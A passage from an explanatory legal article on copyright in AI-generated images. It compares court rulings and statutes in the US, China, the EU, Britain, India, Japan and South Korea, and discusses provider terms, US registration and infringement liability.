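Both men rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside federal agency decisions that are arbitrary or contrary to law. As in Thaler's case, the judge works from the agency's file and doesn't hold a new trial on who made the picture. Sahni's main complaint is that the Office applied a general rule without properly considering his facts. IP & Media Law Updates considers his argument a good one, because the app worked on his own photograph and it is unclear what the Office would want him to exclude. The Office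 could ask him to exclude everything the app added, but an examiner would find it very hard to separate a Van Gogh brushstroke from the roofline it follows.

The outcome may depend on how much deference the judge owes the Office. On facts, such as how Midjourney processes a prompt, the government cites a standard that is "very deferential" to the agency. On the meaning of a statute, judges must decide for themselves, as the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). How much control an author needs under the Copyright Act looks like a question of statutory meaning, while whether Allen had that much control looks like a question of fact. The government's lawyers say that the Office merely applied a settled legal standard to the facts, which would entitle it to deference on both points. That is doubtful, because Millett expressly left open how much control the Act requires.

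Allen would therefore gain most from a ruling that the Office misread the statute. The Office would then have to reconsider his picture under a less demanding test, and it would be under pressure to treat other applicants the same way. A ruling that the Office had explained its decision badly would give him much less, because the Office could refuse the picture again for better reasons. According to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* (2026), Allen wants the court to declare that the work is registrable. The government argues that the Administrative Procedure Act does not allow this relief, and courts in these cases usually send the matter back to the agency.

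A win of either kind would not protect prompted images nationwide, because one trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges and the losing side could appeal. Registration also doesn't settle ownership. In a lawsuit against a copier, a registration obtained within five years of publication creates a presumption that the copyright is valid, but the defendant can challenge it, and the judge can decide that the protected part is small.

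Judge Martinez could also rule against Allen on narrow grounds, by deciding only that the Office's findings about Midjourney were reasonable on the record. That would leave open whether any amount of prompting can make someone an author. The record also concerns Midjourney as it was in 2022. The Review Board relied on the Office's statement that Midjourney "does not understand grammar, sentence structure, or words like humans", and an applicant who used a newer system could argue that this isn't true of that system.

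An infringement suit might answer the question more directly. An applicant whom the Office has refused can still sue a copier, and the judge would have to decide from the evidence both sides bring which parts of the picture a human made. The owner of a valuable image made by prompting who had kept good records could bring such a case without waiting for Allen or Sahni.

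## Where do other countries draw the line?

In most countries, as in the United States, copyright in a picture depends on whether a person made the creative choices. Countries disagree about whether writing prompts can count as making those choices. A Beijing court has held that it can. A Munich court accepted this in principle but refused copyright in all three logos it considered. Britain and India have statutes that name an author for computer-generated works, so a picture may have an owner there even if nobody drew it.

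The Artificial Inventor Project points out that in most countries copyright arises without registration. Courts therefore usually consider whether an AI-generated image is protected when someone sues over copying, often for a small sum. Most rulings so far come from lower courts, and higher courts could still disagree.

### China: a portrait at dusk, then a demand for proof

The Beijing Internet Court's *Li v. Liu* (2023) was the first Chinese ruling on whether copyright covers an AI-generated image. In February 2023 Li made a portrait of a young woman at dusk with Stable Diffusion and posted it on the social network Xiaohongshu, tagged as an AI illustration. A few days later Liu used it to illustrate a poem on another platform, without the watermark that showed Li's user number. Li asked for an apology and 5,000 yuan.

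Li gave the court a video that reproduced the process step by step. Li had downloaded a version of Stable Diffusion tuned for Asian faces and a small add-on for figures in traditional Chinese dress. The prompt had about two dozen phrases describing the subject, the light and the film stock, such as "golden hour" and "film grain". Li copied nearly all of a much longer list of things to avoid from an online forum. Li then set the picture's height, the number of noise-removing steps, the seed and the classifier-free guidance strength. After the first result, Li made three changes: turning down the add-on, changing the seed by one, and adding words such as "shy" and "cool pose". Liu used the fourth picture.

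The judges accepted that the model had drawn nearly all the lines and colours, but they considered Li the author because Li had designed the figure through prompts, arranged the layout through settings, and made revisions. Under their test, the more a user's requests differ from other people's, and the more precisely they describe the elements and composition, the more the picture expresses that user. A mechanical result that anybody would get by following the same steps does not qualify for copyright. Li won the apology and 500 yuan (about $70), the least a Chinese court may award when it cannot calculate the loss.

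Two arguments in the judgment contradict the American view that prompts are never enough. Like the U.S. Copyright Office, the Beijing judges compared the user to a customer briefing an illustrator, but they saw one major difference. A human illustrator has a will and puts personal judgement into the drawing, while a model has no will or judgement of its own. That leaves the user as the only possible author. But a picture can also have no author, so the judges still needed their findings about Li's choices to conclude that Li was the author.

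The judges also noted that when Li changed a few words or settings in court, the tool produced a different picture. They took this as a sign that different people would make different pictures with the same tool. When the U.S. Copyright Office got a different cat picture from the same prompt, it saw that as a sign that users lack control. Both observations are true of the same software, because the picture depends on both the input and chance.

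The facts supported the ruling less well than the reasoning did, because Li had borrowed most of the list of things to avoid, and changing a seed by one just produces another random result. Lin, a scholar at Maastricht University, says the ruling departs from the prevailing view among academics, who often reject copyright in such images.

In March 2025 a court in Changshu also ruled for the maker of an image. National Law Review's *Chinese Court Again Rules AI-Generated Images Are Eligible for Copyright Protection* (2025) describes the image as a half heart on a city waterfront, which its maker generated in Midjourney and edited in Photoshop. A property company used it on WeChat and built a three-dimensional installation from it. Technology's Legal Edge's *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (2025) reports that the court looked for a person's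 original intellectual input, much as the Beijing judges had. The Photoshop edits made this an easier case than Li's.

Within two weeks, on 19 March 2025, the court in Zhangjiagang reached the opposite conclusion in *Feng v. Dongshan Company*. Feng had prompted Midjourney for a children's chair with a jelly texture in the shape of a cute pink butterfly, and got three images. She posted them on Xiaohongshu with the prompt, hoping to interest a furniture maker. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (2025), one of the defendants approached her about a licence, but the talks failed. The defendants then used her published prompt to generate similar designs, revised them several times, and made and sold the chairs. She sued for 200,000 yuan and lost, then lost her appeal to the Suzhou Intermediate People's Court.

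The Asia Business Daily's *AI Prompt-Generated Images Not Protected by Copyright* reports that when the judge asked Feng to recreate the process in court, the same prompt gave a completely different picture. The Zhangjiagang court took this as proof that the output was random and that Feng was therefore not its author. The test is poor proof of that, because with a new seed she would have failed however carefully she had written the prompt. Li passed a similar test partly by having a seed to enter. A better reason for the ruling is that Feng wrote one short prompt and changed nothing afterwards. The court required clear records of the process, with choices and modifications that altered the first output, and she had no such records or modifications.

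Zhou's case shows that the Beijing Internet Court expects creators to have records of how they made an image. Zhou, a content creator, claimed an image titled "Cat Crystal Diamond Pendant", which a technology company and former business partner had used for promotion. The company replied that both sides had worked on the materials and prompts. Zhou had kept no records of the generation and tried to recreate the image during the lawsuit. This failed because, according to National Law Review's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* (2025), Zhou had used the software's function for describing a finished picture, so the words in evidence were not the prompts that had produced the image. The same court that had decided for Li ruled against Zhou, and the appeal court agreed. Judge Wang Yanjie advised creators to keep their prompts, sketches and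 successive versions, with a record of what they selected and modified.

Lawyers disagree about whether Chinese law has changed. Technology's Legal Edge holds that the courts applied one principle throughout, and that Li and the maker of the half heart revised their pictures while Feng did not. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) sees a gradual tightening since 2024. The principle has stayed the same, but the judges in Zhangjiagang treated randomness as evidence against the user, which those in Beijing had not done, and this makes it harder for a claimant to win.

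The Zhangjiagang court also refused copyright in the prompt itself, according to China Law Insight. Another Chinese court did the same on 6 November 2025 for prompts written for an image generator, as McCarthy Tétrault's *Copyright in AI Prompts* (2026) describes. Anyone who publishes a prompt with the picture, as Feng did, therefore lets others copy it freely.

China's Supreme People's Court released its first guidelines for AI disputes on 7 September 2026. MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026) reports that the 24 articles cover fault, platform liability and the burden of proof, but leave open whether AI-generated content can have copyright.

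### The European Union: free and creative choices

Copyright in the EU is national law, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets the directives behind it, and its definition of a work binds every member state. A work must be its author's own intellectual creation, which means it must reflect the author's personality through free and creative choices.

The CJEU gave its most detailed account of those words in December 2025, in *Mio* and *konektra*, two joined disputes about furniture. A Swedish maker of dining tables and the Swiss maker of a modular shelving system accused retailers of copying their designs. According to the CJEU's press release, *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025), a choice isn't free if technical or other constraints dictate it, and a free choice isn't creative unless it bears the imprint of the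 author's personality by giving the object a unique appearance.

Neither maker had used AI, but three of the Court's points matter to anyone who has.

- Judges may not presume creative choices. They have to find them in the shape of the object, according to IPPT's *CJEU about the originality, concept of work and copyright infringement* (2025).
- The author's intentions may help but never decide the matter, and the law covers them only as far as the author expressed them in the work. A user who had a fox clearly in mind, and let the model determine how it looked, gains nothing from the idea.
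- The mere possibility that somebody else could make something similar is no reason to refuse copyright. A defendant can't win simply by arguing that any user of the model might have got the same fox.

The Municipal Court in Prague decided Europe's first well-known case on an AI-generated image in October 2023. The claimant had asked DALL·E for a picture of two parties signing a business contract in a formal setting, with only their hands showing. A law firm copied the image from his website. The court held that under Czech law only a natural person can be an author, so the model could not be one. It did not recognise the claimant as the author either, because his only evidence that the image came from his prompt was his own statement. The court added that the prompt at most supplied a theme or idea. He would probably have lost on this last point even with perfect records, because nothing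 in his request determined how the hands looked.

AG München's *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (2026), a Munich local court judgment of 13 February, contains by far the fullest European discussion of prompting. The claimant had made three logos with a generative model and put them on his website, and an acquaintance copied them. The two men had previously argued about copyright in AI output, and the court suspected they were litigating partly out of academic interest. It decided the case anyway because they also had a real dispute over the use of the logos.

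The claimant compared himself to a sculptor who chisels, looks, and corrects until the stone matches the idea in his head. The Munich court agreed that prompting can in principle amount to authorship, even when the creative influence builds up over several prompts. But that influence has to shape the output in a way an outsider can clearly identify. The court considers this test met only when the creative elements in the prompts dominate the output so much that the whole object counts as the user's own original creation. Time, care and the price of the software are irrelevant, and the claimant has the burden of proof.

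His logo of a laptop with a law book floating before the screen failed at once, because its prompt was a two-line request for something "simple but unusual". His logo of an envelope in front of a columned building also failed, although he had written and tested a 1,700-character prompt for it. That prompt asked for a design "with clear evidence of creative interpretation", which amounts to asking the model to supply the creativity. It also gave the model a choice of waves, rays or concentric circles and let it add any colours that seemed fitting. The court compared the prompt to a written order to a human designer.

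The third logo, a handshake with a ringing bell, had the strongest claim to protection. The claimant picked one of four suggestions and revised it through a series of instructions. Some only corrected mistakes, such as fingers in the wrong skin colour. Others asked for a "more artistic" bell or more delicate hands, which left the artistic choices to the model. He also told the model to give the hand in the suit sleeve darker skin and the bare hand lighter skin, to represent diversity. That looks like an expressive choice and is visible in the result, but the court found that it had only a slight effect on a design that came mainly from the model.

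The result is probably right for the logo as a whole. But the court did not consider a narrower copyright covering only the claimant's own changes, which EU law seems to allow. In *Mio* the CJEU held that an author inspired by existing material can have copyright limited to his own creative elements. That approach would be close to the American practice of registering only the human part. The Munich judgment comes from the lowest civil court, so other German judges may decide differently.

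Italy has written the human authorship requirement into its copyright act. Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, amended the 1941 act to specify that it protects works of human ingenuity, including those made with AI tools if they result from the author's intellectual work. The amendment does not define how much intellectual work is enough, so Italian judges will presumably look to the CJEU for a standard.

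### Britain and India: an author by statute

British law took a different course long before image models existed. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers works that a computer generates without a human author. By a legal fiction, it treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating the work as its author. The copyright lasts 50 years from the year the work was made, much less than for a work with a human author.

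It is unclear whether the arrangements for an AI-generated image are made by the user, who writes the prompt, or by the model provider, which built and trained the system. The best-known decision on the section, *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006), concerned the pictures that a computer pool game shows during play. The judge held that their author was the person who had designed the game and written its software, not the player, who had contributed nothing artistic. The case is only a rough guide, because someone who types a prompt does more to shape the picture than a player who aims a cue.

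British law also requires an artistic work to be original. In 2023 the Court of Appeal confirmed that this means the author's own intellectual creation, the same test as in the EU. A work without a human author can hardly reflect its author's free and creative choices, so a strict reading of the test leaves section 9(3) with almost nothing to apply to. A judge could avoid that by treating the section as an exception with a lower standard, but no British court has clearly done so. In its consultation of December 2024 the government said it would prefer to remove this protection unless respondents showed that it brought real benefits. Repeal requires an Act of Parliament, and a company that plans to rely on the section should check whether it is still in force. Repeal would not affect AI-assisted images, whose human authors have ordinary copyright.

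India has a similar provision, added in 1994, and its Copyright Office has now faced the same conflict. The case concerned Stephen Thaler's picture of railway tracks, for which the American courts had refused copyright. Thaler applied in India in May 2022, naming his AI system DABUS as the author. The *Copyright Office Order* (2026), dated 31 August 2026, rejected his application, but on grounds that almost any other applicant would have welcomed.

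The Indian Registrar treated originality and authorship as separate questions, which American law combines. Indian law requires an original work to be independently created and to show a minimal degree of creativity. The Registrar looked for these in the picture itself and found it original because its arrangement of forms and colours was neither copied from any identified work nor a predetermined result of the process. For a computer-generated work, the statute defines the author as "the person who causes the work to be created". DABUS is not a legal person, so the Registrar took this to be Thaler, who had designed the system, chosen how to train it, and fed it photographs he had taken himself.

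Thaler argued that "person" need not mean a human being, because an Indian company can be the statutory author of a film. The Registrar answered that the law already recognises companies as persons but has never recognised software as one. Thyagarajan, in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*, reports that the order also rejected a comparison with Hindu idols, which can be legal persons in India. Thaler's claim to own the copyright also failed, because DABUS, if it were the author, would have to sign the rights over to him in writing, which it cannot do.

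The Registrar offered to let Stephen Thaler name himself as the author, but he refused unless the register also recognised DABUS as the generator. SpicyIP's *Originality Without Authorship* (2026) interprets the offer as a hint that this might have helped his application. The order leaves him free to apply again in his own name, but he appealed instead. According to Thyagarajan's *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author*, a judge asked for a response to the appeal on 26 November 2026 and set the next hearing for March 2027.

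The order is less favourable to ordinary users of image services than it may look. The Registrar found originality where a person supplies and curates the inputs, then configures and starts the process. Thaler had done all of this, and he said he used no text prompt. Someone who types a sentence into a commercial service has curated and configured very little, though they may still have "caused" the picture. The Registrar expressly declined to rule on other forms of AI use.

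In 2020 Ankit Sahni, who is now Thaler's lawyer in India, obtained an Indian copyright registration for *SURYAST* with the RAGHAV app as co-author. The Copyright Office later sent a withdrawal notice that questioned the app's legal status as an author, ThePrint reports.

### Japan and South Korea

In November 2025, police in Chiba, near Tokyo, sent prosecutors a case against a man who had used another person's AI-generated image on a book cover without permission. The image's maker used Stable Diffusion and said he had entered more than 20,000 prompts. The police evidently thought the image was protected by copyright. Their opinion has no legal force, because in Japan prosecutors decide whether to charge and only a court can rule on copyright.

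Under guidance that Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs issued in 2024, a user can become the author of an image by giving detailed instructions that describe creative expression, or by repeatedly checking the result and revising the prompt. The number of attempts, even 20,000, is not enough by itself, and neither is choosing one picture among many. Jason Allen says he repeatedly checked and revised in this way to make the picture that the U.S. Copyright Office refused to register. He would have a better chance in Japan if he were willing to disclose his prompts.

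South Korea is closer to the United States. Its statute defines a work as a creative production that expresses human thoughts and emotions. Under 2025 registration guidance from the government and the Korea Copyright Commission, an applicant cannot register a picture made by prompts alone, but can register human edits or the selection and arrangement of generated material. In late 2023 the Commission registered *AI Suro's Wife*, a film with AI-generated images, as a compilation, much as the American office had treated Kashtanova's comic book.

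### Differences of law and differences of evidence

Some of these results would change if the claimant had kept better records, and others would change only if the claimant had sued in another country. Considering how another country's court would treat the same case file helps to tell them apart.

Zhou would probably lose anywhere, because a person who cannot show how a picture was made can hardly show which choices in it were human. The claimant in Prague also failed for lack of evidence. Saved prompts and intermediate versions would at least have let the judges in both cases consider the claimants' choices.

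Even with a complete file, Li's success would depend on the court. Li won in Beijing, but the Munich court would probably have seen phrases such as "perfect skin" and "film grain" as general instructions that left the real design to the model. The U.S. Copyright Office would have refused the picture because Li only used prompts and settings. The law in these places differs on how far a person's choices must determine what the viewer sees. Thaler's picture is a plainer example. It was refused in Washington because it had no human author, but that would not have stopped him from registering it in India in his own name.

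Courts also treat records of the creative process differently. Chinese judges want to see one, and a good one can greatly strengthen a claim. In the EU, after *Mio*, the record is only an aid, and the claimant must still point to creative choices in the picture itself. An artist who records the inpainting, as Kent Keirsey did, has useful evidence in both places. Copyright is national, so without such a record the lemonade company could hold copyright in its fox in one country while anyone could copy it in another.

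| Country | Test | Effect of prompting alone | Leading ruling, statute or guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Original intellectual input by a person, with proof of the process | Can be enough if specific and revised; one short prompt is not | *Li v. Liu* (2023); *Feng v. Dongshan Company* (2025) |
| Germany | Free and creative choices that dominate the output | Possible in principle; failed for all three logos | Munich local court, 142 C 9786/25 (2026) |
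| Czech Republic | Creative work of a natural person | Not enough; the prompt was at most an idea | Municipal Court in Prague (2023) |
| Italy | Result of the author's intellectual work, with AI as an aid | Not specified | Law 132/2025 |
| United Kingdom | Originality; for works with no human author, whoever made the necessary arrangements | Unclear | Section 9(3) of the 1988 Act; *Nova v. Mazooma* (2006) |
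| India | Minimal creativity in the work; the author is the person who caused it | Undecided | Copyright Office order on Thaler (2026), under appeal |
| Japan | Creative contribution by a person | Can be enough if detailed and revised | Agency for Cultural Affairs guidance (2024); no court ruling in the Chiba case |
| South Korea | Human thoughts and emotions in creative form | Not enough | Registration guidance (2025) |

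## What does a company own when it uses an AI-generated image?

A company owns only as much of an AI-generated image as the law recognises, and a contract with the tool's provider cannot add to that. The contract does determine whether the provider keeps a claim to the image and who else may use it.

### What the providers hand over

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the user owns the output "as between you and OpenAI", and OpenAI assigns to the user all its rights in it, "if any". American law gives OpenAI no copyright in a picture that its model made from a prompt, so it has no copyright to assign. The words "as between" also limit the promise to the two parties, so it doesn't bind a rival who photographs the lemonade fox on a bus shelter. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same clause for users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain.

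Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026) give users ownership "to the fullest extent possible under applicable law". Adobe (2026) treats output from its Firefly image tool as the user's own content, and its terms for business customers (Adobe, 2025) name the customer as the owner. Google (2026) promises only not to claim ownership, and its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, which cover developers who build on its models, add a warning about similar output.

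| Provider | Ownership of the output | Similar output for other users | Conditions a business may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | User owns it; OpenAI assigns any rights it has | Possible; each user owns only their own | No presenting output as human-made |
| Midjourney | User owns it, as far as the law allows | No clause, but other users may remix public images | Companies with revenue above $1 million need a Pro or Mega plan to own their images |
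| Adobe | Output is the user's content, but intellectual property rights may not protect it | Possible | No removing watermarks or Content Credentials, the signed record of a file's origin |
| Google | Google makes no claim, and assigns nothing | Google reserves the right to generate it | No misleading people into thinking a human made it |

Whether a provider assigns its rights or only promises not to claim them could matter in Britain, where section 9(3) may make the provider the author of a computer-generated picture. OpenAI assigns its rights, so its customer would then have a copyright to enforce, if a court accepted online terms as the signed document that a British assignment requires. Google only promises not to claim ownership, so its customer would have no copyright to enforce against a rival.

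Under Midjourney's terms, a designer at a large agency who uses a cheap personal plan doesn't own the images. Midjourney has no better claim to American copyright in them, but the agency is in breach of contract if it promised its client full ownership. Midjourney also takes a permanent, irrevocable licence to copy, adapt and sublicense everything users generate or upload. By default, other people can see and remix the images. The Pro and Mega plans include a Stealth mode, but Midjourney promises only "best efforts" to keep those images unpublished, and the mode doesn't hide anything made in a shared chatroom. An agency that uses Midjourney therefore cannot honestly promise a client exclusive rights.

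Two customers can also get much the same picture from a model without either copying the other. Suppose a second drinks company asks for a fox in a striped scarf and receives an image almost identical to the first company's. The first company would have no claim against the second, even in a country that protects prompted images.

### Registering a label in the United States

The American registration form requires some care when AI made part of the work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) sets out the rules, and its *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2023) is the transcript of a June webinar in which officials worked through examples.

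1. Decide whether the AI material is more than minimal. The test is whether it would qualify for copyright if a person had made it. If the applicant drew a car and a deer and a model generated the forest behind them, the forest needs disclosing. If the applicant drew everything and used AI only to sharpen the picture or turn the background from green to blue, it doesn't.
2. Use the Standard Application. The Copyright Alliance's *Three Takeaways When Registering Your Copyright in an AI-Assisted Work* explains that the Office's other forms have no field for excluding material.
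3. Name the human author, or the employer, and describe the human contribution in the "Author Created" field. The image model and its provider do not belong there.
4. On the "Limitation of Claim" screen, exclude the AI material in one space and list the new human material in the other. For a label, the entries might be "fox generated by artificial intelligence" and "text and hand-painted border". The system returns an error if the applicant fills in only one.
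5. Submit the complete label, including the excluded fox.

The Copyright Office asks applicants to exclude AI-generated material in a sentence and does not need a log of every prompt. An applicant who is unsure can state that the work contains AI-generated material, and the examiner will write back with questions. The Fashion Law reports that the government insists on the exclusion because the public register would otherwise mislead people about what the owner can claim.

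A company that starts from its own drawing can register the drawing before running it through a model. The officials called this the cleanest claim, since the application then needs no disclosure. They compared it to an author who writes a book in Spanish and has AI translate it into English. Anyone who copies the English version also copies the Spanish one, so the author can sue on the Spanish registration. For pictures, the comparison works only if the drawing is still visible in the final image.

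Applicants who forgot to mention AI can correct a pending application by contacting the Copyright Office, or fix an existing registration by filing a supplementary registration. If they do nothing, the Office may cancel the registration. A court may also disregard the registration under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act, but only if the applicant knew the information was inaccurate and the Office would have refused registration had it known.

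The Supreme Court explained the first condition in *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022). Unicolors, a fabric company, had registered 31 designs in one application. After losing a copying case over one of them, H&M argued that the designs did not qualify for joint registration. The Court held that an applicant who honestly misunderstands the law, like one who honestly mistakes the facts, doesn't "know" that the form is wrong. But it added that a judge may infer knowledge from the circumstances, including wilful blindness.

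A café owner who registered a Midjourney poster without having heard of the 2023 guidance might be safe under that ruling, but a company whose lawyers file copyright applications every month would have trouble claiming not to know about it. The second condition helps the owner of a label with human-written text, because the Office would probably have registered a narrower claim instead of refusing, as it would have done for raw output. An owner who has to apply again may also have lost the chance to claim statutory damages (which a court can award without proof of loss) and legal fees, because American law generally reserves both for owners who registered early.

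### When the other side says a machine made it

Copyright registration is largely an honour system because it is hard to prove that an image came from a model, according to PC Gamer's *AI-generated images still can't be copyrighted*.

The owner loses that comfort in a lawsuit. The copyright claims over Zhou's pendant and the three Munich logos failed after defendants disputed the human contribution. American defendants have so far raised the subject indirectly. In *Vedros v. Sterling Group*, decided in Pennsylvania on 14 May 2026, a puppy seller had copied a commercial photographer's picture of a dog on a scale for a blog post about overweight dogs. The seller argued that this was fair use because AI could have generated something similar, so the original had no real market to damage. Judge Matthew Brann answered that the seller could also have photographed its own dogs, and that its reasoning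 would limit copyright to works no person or machine could recreate, according to Reed Smith's *This is not the defense you're looking for*.

The ruling protects a company that pays an illustrator to draw its fox. A rival cannot excuse copying the drawing by arguing that a model could easily have made one like it. The ruling doesn't help the owner of a generated image, because it concerned a photograph taken by a person.

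Defendants can also demand evidence of how a work was made. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney for copyright infringement, and a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some data on their own use of AI, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. The judge rejected Midjourney's broader requests as irrelevant or as seeking material prepared for the lawsuit. A drinks company that sued over a label would probably face narrower questions, which its designer would have to answer under oath. The company would have less chance of avoiding them, because the main dispute would be over how one picture was made.

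### Other ways to stop a rival

A trade mark is a sign that tells buyers which business a product comes from. Protection depends on how buyers understand the sign, not on who drew it, so an AI-generated fox can qualify. Registration can last indefinitely if the owner keeps using the mark and renewing the registration. For a logo or mascot that will stay on a product for years, a trade mark is usually the best substitute for copyright.

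Trade mark law is poorly suited to protecting a campaign picture, because buyers are unlikely to see a fox that appears on bus shelters for six weeks as a sign of which company a product comes from. Even a registered mark mostly stops rivals from using a similar sign on similar goods in a way that would confuse buyers, though famous marks get broader protection. It would probably not stop a shop from selling the fox as a nursery print. American judges also resist using trade mark law to fill gaps in copyright, as the Supreme Court did in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), a dispute over an old television series whose copyright had expired.

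Registered design protects the appearance of a product, which in the EU and Britain includes packaging and graphic symbols, for up to 25 years. Unlike copyright, it lets the owner stop a rival who arrived at the same design independently, so it would work against the second drinks company with the matching fox. The design has to be new, and the registration can be challenged if somebody else published the same fox first. A company's own publication doesn't count against it if it applies within twelve months, but that period may start when the image appears in a public Midjourney gallery.

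Jurisdictions differ on whether a design needs a human designer. British law treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for a computer-generated design as its author, much as it does for copyright. EU law refers to a designer and has no such rule, so the position there is unsettled. In the United States, the equivalent is a design patent, which requires a human inventor. Stephen Thaler lost on that requirement too, in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), which concerned ordinary patents but interpreted the same statute.

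Unfair competition law is a weaker option. In Germany, a business can act against an imitation that misleads buyers about its origin or exploits the original product's reputation. In Britain, a claim of passing off requires an established reputation among buyers and a misleading imitation. Neither law bans copying as such. In *Sears, Roebuck v. Stiffel* (1964), the US Supreme Court held that a state may not forbid copying an article that no federal patent or copyright protects.

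A licence agreement can limit a distributor or franchisee to using the fox on certain products, but it cannot bind anyone who has not agreed to it. Secrecy helps only before launch, when it stops a rival from using the image first. Adobe's *Firefly Legal FAQs* (2024) treat a business customer's output as that customer's confidential information. Midjourney does not keep output confidential by default, and OpenAI may train on what individual users enter unless they opt out. Unreleased packaging is therefore safer in a business account with confidentiality terms.

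### Records and agency contracts

Useful records show what a person decided and where those decisions appear in the finished picture. For a label, they include the dated sketch, the prompts with the seed and model version, the outputs the designer rejected, and the layered working file that keeps the hand-painted parts separate. Kent Keirsey's time-lapse recording showed his decisions for *A Single Piece of American Cheese*. Somebody has to save this material as the work is done, because regenerating an image years later may fail, as Zhou found.

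Records can also narrow a company's copyright claim. A company that expects an American lawsuit must preserve its files and hand over relevant ones, which may show that the designer only corrected the colour. This risk doesn't justify deleting records, but it is a reason to review them before sending a threatening letter.

Most images reach the company through an agency, which is the tool provider's customer. In the United States, a label made by an outside agency usually doesn't count as a work made for hire, so the client needs a written assignment of any copyright. Under an older standard contract, the agency promises original work and transfers full copyright in it, but that copyright may not exist.

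Newer clauses address this more directly. They commonly require the agency to get written consent before using generative AI in final artwork, to use only approved tools, and to say which parts a model made. A careful client also asks for the working files and the right to the agency's help with a registration. For a logo or mascot, the client can specify that a person must draw the central figure. The agency will want to limit its promise to the rights that exist and exclude any warranty that the picture qualifies for copyright. That seems fair if the client knew about the AI use and accepted a lower price for it. The indemnity determines who pays if the fox turns out to resemble somebody else's.

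### Four versions of one label

Suppose a rival copies the fox on the lemonade company's bottle label. The answers here follow the Copyright Office's interpretation of American law and assume the company has not registered the fox as a trade mark or design.

In the first version, the designer types a prompt and prints the result, so the rival can reproduce the fox exactly, on cans or anything else. A win for Jason Allen could change that, but his case was still undecided when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) discussed it in July. In China, a detailed prompt with documented revisions might be enough to stop the rival. If the fox were a registered trade mark for soft drinks, the company could act against the rival's cans in either country.

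In the second version, the designer draws the fox in ink, with its head cocked and one end of the scarf trailing over the bottle, and a model adds colour, fur and light. The company owns the pose, the outline and the scarf as far as they are still visible. It can therefore stop a rival from copying the whole fox, which includes those parts, but not from using the fur and evening light on a fox in a different pose, because the model added them.

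The choice of tool matters most when the designer starts from an ink drawing. If the designer uploaded the drawing to Midjourney in the default public mode, the terms allow other users to remix it, and a rival might rely on that permission in a dispute with the company. Registering the ink drawing first gives the company a clean copyright certificate but doesn't cancel the licence to other users.

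In the third version, a model generates the fox and the designer repaints its face and scarf by hand, leaving the pier and the sea unchanged. The company can stop a copy that includes the new face, but it cannot stop a rival from cropping the image to just the pier and using that. The rival could also use the original output if it were in a public gallery. If the designer had only sharpened the image and evened out the colours, the company would have the same rights as in the first version.

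In the fourth version, the fox is raw AI output, and the designer arranges it with a short story about the lemonade, a ring of hand-drawn lemons and a patterned border. As with *Zarya of the Dawn*, the copyright covers the human work and the arrangement but not the generated picture. The company could stop a rival from reprinting the label, the story or the lemons, but not from copying the fox into its own layout.

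How much copyright protection the fourth version gets depends on what the designer added around the fox. American copyright doesn't cover brand names, short slogans or ordinary lettering. When the copyright in an arrangement is thin, courts often find infringement only if the copy is nearly identical. A label with only the fox, the word "Lemonade" and a list of ingredients may contain nothing the company can protect by copyright.

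## Who is liable when an AI-generated image copies someone else's work?

Anyone who makes, prints or publishes an infringing image can be liable, and the business that publishes it is often the easiest to sue. American law gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to copy a work and display it publicly, so the drinks company infringes the illustrator's copyright if its poster copies her fox. The agency that made the poster can be liable too. It is less clear whether the company behind the image model is also liable, and most of the large lawsuits are about that question.

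### What the illustrator has to prove

The illustrator must own a valid copyright and show that the poster copies her protected expression. American courts first ask whether the defendant's picture derives from hers. Usually nobody witnesses the copying, so she can instead show that the defendant had a reasonable chance to see her book (access) and that the similarities are unlikely to be a coincidence (probative similarity).

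She must also show substantial similarity, meaning that the poster reproduces enough of what copyright protects in her work. In a New York dispute over a series of fantasy novels, described in Loeb & Loeb's *Freeman v. Deebs-Elkenaney* (2026), the judge assumed access and probative similarity and considered only substantial similarity. A defendant that had access to the original can therefore still win if it took only ideas.

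Image models complicate the question of access. The agency's designer may never have seen the picture book, which would be a good defence if she had drawn the fox herself. But the model may have trained on the book, and American courts have not clearly settled whether a model's access counts as its user's. They probably will decide that it does, because otherwise anyone could escape liability by running a picture through a model. Courts already hold people liable for copying they don't remember. In 1976, a judge held George Harrison liable for unconsciously reusing the tune of an older pop song.

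Lack of intent is no defence to infringement in the United States. It affects only the amount of money. An owner can ask for statutory damages, which a court sets within these limits for each work infringed:

- $750 to $30,000 in an ordinary case;
- up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, which includes reckless disregard of the owner's rights;
- as little as $200 if the infringer neither knew nor had reason to know.

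The court makes one award per work, however many posters the company printed. The illustrator qualifies for this award only if she registered the book before the infringement began or within three months of publishing it. Otherwise she must prove her actual loss, such as an unpaid licence fee, and any profit the company made from her fox.

These sums are usually bearable for one poster, but they grow when the defendant copies many works. Warner Bros. claims up to $150,000 per work in its suit against Midjourney, according to Piracy Monitor's *Warner Bros. Discovery sues Midjourney AI platform provider for massive copyright infringement*. At that maximum, 100 works would cost $15 million. The sum can also grow if an advertiser leaves its posters up after the illustrator's letter arrives, since it can hardly claim innocence from then on.

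### Style is free, characters are not

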